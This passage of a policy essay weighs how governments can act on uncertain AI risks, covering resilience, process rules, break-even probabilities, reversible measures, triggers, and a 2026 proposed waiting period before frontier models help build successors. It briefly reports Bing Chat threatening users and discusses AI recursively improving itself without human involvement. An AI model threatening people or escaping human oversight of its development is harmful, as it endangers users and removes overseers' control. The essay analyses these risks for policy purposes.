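But if nobody can reliably estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is too small to justify a precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

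Military planners argue about how likely a particular war is, but as Sarma and colleagues note, they don't wait to agree on a probability before preparing. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. The comparison supports drawing up plans for AI emergencies, but it is much weaker support for restricting companies, because a restriction has drawbacks from the first day, while a war plan costs little if the war never comes.

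### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favor *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand harm, whatever its source. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

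The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* mainly argues against *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands. It calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Suppose a control on who can obtain a model stops 90% of attacks and lets through 10%. Five independent defences that each stop half would together let through about 3%. But real defences are rarely independent, since one flaw in widely used software could defeat several of them at once.

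The essay also objects to drastic measures on principle. According to a summary by the researcher Stephen Downes, it argues that such measures restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

The essay accepts that resilience is difficult because far more people have to act. A government can regulate a few AI companies much faster than it can improve security at every hospital. Resilience also depends on foresight, because a health ministry with limited money has to choose between computer backups and vaccine factories. The two approaches can work together. A short delay in releasing a model gives hospitals time to repair their systems, though the delay is useful only if they do so.

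### Premature rules, present harms and large companies

A rule can go out of date even if the warning behind it was correct. Several AI laws, including California's, use a threshold of training computing power to define which models they cover. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model as capable as one that just met the threshold could be trained two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover it. Xavier also points out that recent gains have come partly from further training and from giving models more computing power when they answer, so a rule based only on the scale of training will be incomplete.

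Work on future risks can also take staff and money from efforts to address present harms. Xavier suggests immediate safeguards where people are already being hurt, as with scams and non-consensual sexual images, and monitoring with agreed thresholds where the danger is still emerging. Some measures, such as good backups for hospitals, help with both.

The third worry is that large companies will benefit from rules their smaller rivals can't afford. If mandatory audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, as New York's does, but then it won't cover a small company that releases a dangerous model.

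### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get. What researchers know about AI depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so other developers could not learn from the failure.

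The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it applies less well to AI. By the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry denied it, but comparable evidence doesn't yet exist for many of the AI risks discussed here.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to keep records. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They think scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require record-keeping sooner, because the records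 will reduce the uncertainty.

One list of 15 such measures includes registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in place, and Britain had one, its AI institute.

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about safety worries, even internally, unless the law requires them to write those worries down. An opponent could use a written record in court, so lawyers commonly advise engineers not to make one.

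Critics might object that paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. They probably underestimate the burden when they call the harm from excess paperwork practically negligible, because a risk assessment takes skilled staff and the resulting report produces no benefit if no official reads it.

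### The break-even rule

Process rules are cheap enough that a government can often adopt them without estimating a probability. More expensive precautions need some comparison of costs and benefits. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, its expected benefit is *pL*. The precaution is worth its cost if *pL* > *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/*L*

This rule gave the 5% break-even point for the programme against the Take-Off scenario. If the programme prevented only half as much damage, the figure would double to 10%.

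The rule stops being useful when *L* has no limit. Some people regard human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. The table shows how the break-even probability of a £1 billion precaution changes as the loss grows.

| Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| £10 billion | 10% |
| £1 trillion | 0.1% |
| £1,000 trillion | 1 in a million |
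| Unlimited | Anything above zero |

In the last row, every precaution with any chance of working is justified whatever its drawbacks, so the rule can't rank them. It can even support opposite policies. Pausing AI development has some chance of preventing a catastrophe by giving safety researchers more time, and some chance of causing one by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

A government can still compare measures by how much each reduces the probability of disaster for the same money. A measure that cuts it by 0.02 percentage points is better than one that cuts it by 0.01, however large the loss would be. But the government can't use this comparison to decide how much to spend in total.

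The rule also gives little guidance when *p* is a guess. Suppose a precaution that would remove the risk of extinction from AI had a break-even probability of 1.5%. The tournament experts' estimate of 3% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Averaging the two doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is 1.7%, just above break-even, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher figure, is 1.1%, below it.

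The calculation helps most when all credible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even probability. If that probability were 0.1%, both groups would support the precaution, and at 10% neither would.

### Measures that can be undone

The simple rule also leaves out the option of acting later. Suppose a permanent restriction costs £1 billion in total and has a 15% chance of preventing a £10 billion loss. Its expected net benefit is £500 million, so a government following the rule would act now.

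Now suppose research will show within a year whether the danger is real, and a tenth of the damage would occur during that year. The government could also introduce the restriction for a trial year at a cost of £100 million, then drop it if the danger turns out not to be real.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict permanently now | 0.15 × £10 billion − £1 billion | £500 million |
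| Wait a year, then decide | 0.15 × (£9 billion − £1 billion) | £1,200 million |
| Restrict now, drop it if the danger is false | 0.15 × (£10 billion − £1 billion) − 0.85 × £100 million | £1,265 million |

Waiting is much better than a permanent restriction, but acting now is slightly better than waiting if the government can reverse the decision with little loss. If most of the damage would come in the first year, waiting would be the worst choice. The example favors waiting by assuming that a year of research would settle the question.

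The measures below run roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Measure | How a government could reverse it | What it could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Stop at any time | The money spent |
| Reporting duties | Repeal them or let them expire | Staff time, and any secrets that leaked |
| Better defences for hospitals | Stop further spending | The money spent, though the defences stay useful |
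| A temporary wait before companies use a new model | Lift it within days | Lost time, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Licences for developers | Abolish them, probably against the wishes of licence holders | Companies that never started |
| An international ban | Withdraw from the treaty | Trust between governments |

Officials should also ask how easily the effects of doing nothing could be reversed. If a government lets a company publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later government can undo the release. Ease of reversal can't be the only criterion, because monitoring is the easiest measure to stop but prevents no harm unless somebody acts on the results.

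### Triggers and if-then commitments

A *trigger* is an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that starts a review or an action. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action when the trigger occurs. Such a commitment can help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. An official who thinks a dangerous capability is decades away should expect the commitment to impose very little burden, and one who expects the capability next year gets a promise of action.

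Xavier wants some responses to be automatic, such as tighter access controls or a suspension. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top marks on tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a system reaches them, as in the disagreement over whether Anthropic has met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

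A compromise would be to make only temporary measures automatic. When a trigger occurs, a restriction could start by default and end after, say, 60 days unless ministers renewed it. Ministers could cancel it sooner if they published their reasons. This would keep ministers in control while requiring them to make a decision.

The right trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Policies for workers can respond to observed job losses, but retraining programmes and extra unemployment insurance take time to set up, so a government has to build them beforehand and use the trigger to start them.

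### Testing RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, say planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The software trigger is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't specify a success rate or say whether "multiweek" means two weeks or ten. Suppose the best model now has a time horizon of 40 hours at 50% success and 8 hours at 80% success, and both double every 3.6 months.

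| Reading of the trigger | When AI would meet it |
|---|---|
| One success on an 80-hour project | Probably already, since each attempt would succeed about 35% of the time |
| 80-hour projects at 50% success | About March 2027 |
| 120-hour projects at 80% success | About January 2028 |

The same words therefore cover more than a year of expected progress. The trigger also doesn't specify who decides. AISI or METR could make the measurement, but neither can require a ministry to respond.

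The research trigger is much less clear. At an imaginary company, AI might write 90% of the code, run 60% of the experiments and choose 5% of the research directions. Whether AI had automated over half of the research would depend on which of these counted.

Even a simple count of tasks could mislead. If people carry out 100 experiments a year and AI agents then add 150 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have run, AI does 60% of the experiments but hasn't replaced anyone. Only the companies have the data, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could choose the definition that gave the lowest figure. The trigger also doesn't specify whether one company or the whole industry has to pass 50%.

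This vagueness matters less for the purpose Sarma and colleagues had in mind, which was to prompt a reassessment. A legal duty would need something closer to this:

| | Software projects | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Longest tasks completed at 50% success, on a secret set of tasks | Share of staff hours that AI has replaced on a fixed list of research tasks |
| Threshold | 80 hours | 50% at any leading company |
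| Who measures | AISI, with a second team repeating the test | The company, with an outside evaluator checking its records |
| Who decides | The head of AISI, within two weeks | The head of AISI, within two weeks |
| What follows | Ministers publish a revised plan within 60 days | Ministers publish a revised plan within 60 days |

A fixed list of research tasks would stop companies from changing the figure by adding trivial work, but the list would slowly go out of date as research changed, so somebody would have to revise it on a schedule.

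### Review clauses

A *review clause* is a part of a law that requires someone to re-examine the law by a certain date. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, including the definition of a frontier model.

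Annual reviews of definitions are sensible because a computing threshold can quickly become obsolete. Even if task length doubled only every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between full reviews. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their own AI arrangements every three or six months and look at incidents, near misses and new models each time. A legislature can't amend a statute that often, but it can put the principles in the law and let a regulator update the numbers.

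A review clause doesn't oblige anyone to change anything. A *sunset clause* is stronger, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. This makes a mistaken rule easier to remove, but it also lets opponents end a good one by blocking its renewal. A sunset clause also doesn't guarantee that a temporary power will end. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

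### Amodei's waiting period

A proposal that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in November 2026 brings many of these problems together. In September, he had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with what AI could do. His 30 November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law, including a waiting period before companies could use a much more capable new model to help build its successors.

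The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. It is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, so the proposal is an example of acting before a risk is proven.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The recommended period was 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed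 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Many critics thought this was too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer worse than expected, having earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the idea of a waiting period but estimated that it would not delay progress by much.

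| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a very uncertain model. The top row generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model probably understates the effect slightly.

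The effect is modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. During a 75-day wait, the company does 150 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 225. With the new model, it can make up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days, so the wait delays progress by only 25 days.

Other critics objected to who had made the proposal or who would probably benefit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A law that put an independent agency in charge would partly address his concern about self-regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning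 that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). According to Parekh, however, the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so Sacks's objection is stronger for a company trying to catch up with the leaders than for businesses that use small models.

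*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Congress had passed no new AI law in the eleven weeks after the September essay, although the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

The deepest disagreement is about China. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Someone who agrees with Amodei that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices will find the 60-to-90-day wait more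 reasonable.

The proposal needs work before it can serve as a trigger. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a company could release ten models in a row, each 5% better than the last by some measure. Each improvement might be too small to count as significant, although together they would amount to about 63%. The exemption for safety research is also difficult, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Inspectors would need to see what researchers were doing with each model, and another of Amodei's principles would give outside evaluators that access.

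The waiting period would be easy to reverse, since an agency could shorten or end it within days. It would also give evaluators time to examine a model before it started work on its successor. METR needs at least one or two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon, so a 14-day wait would leave almost no time to act on the result.
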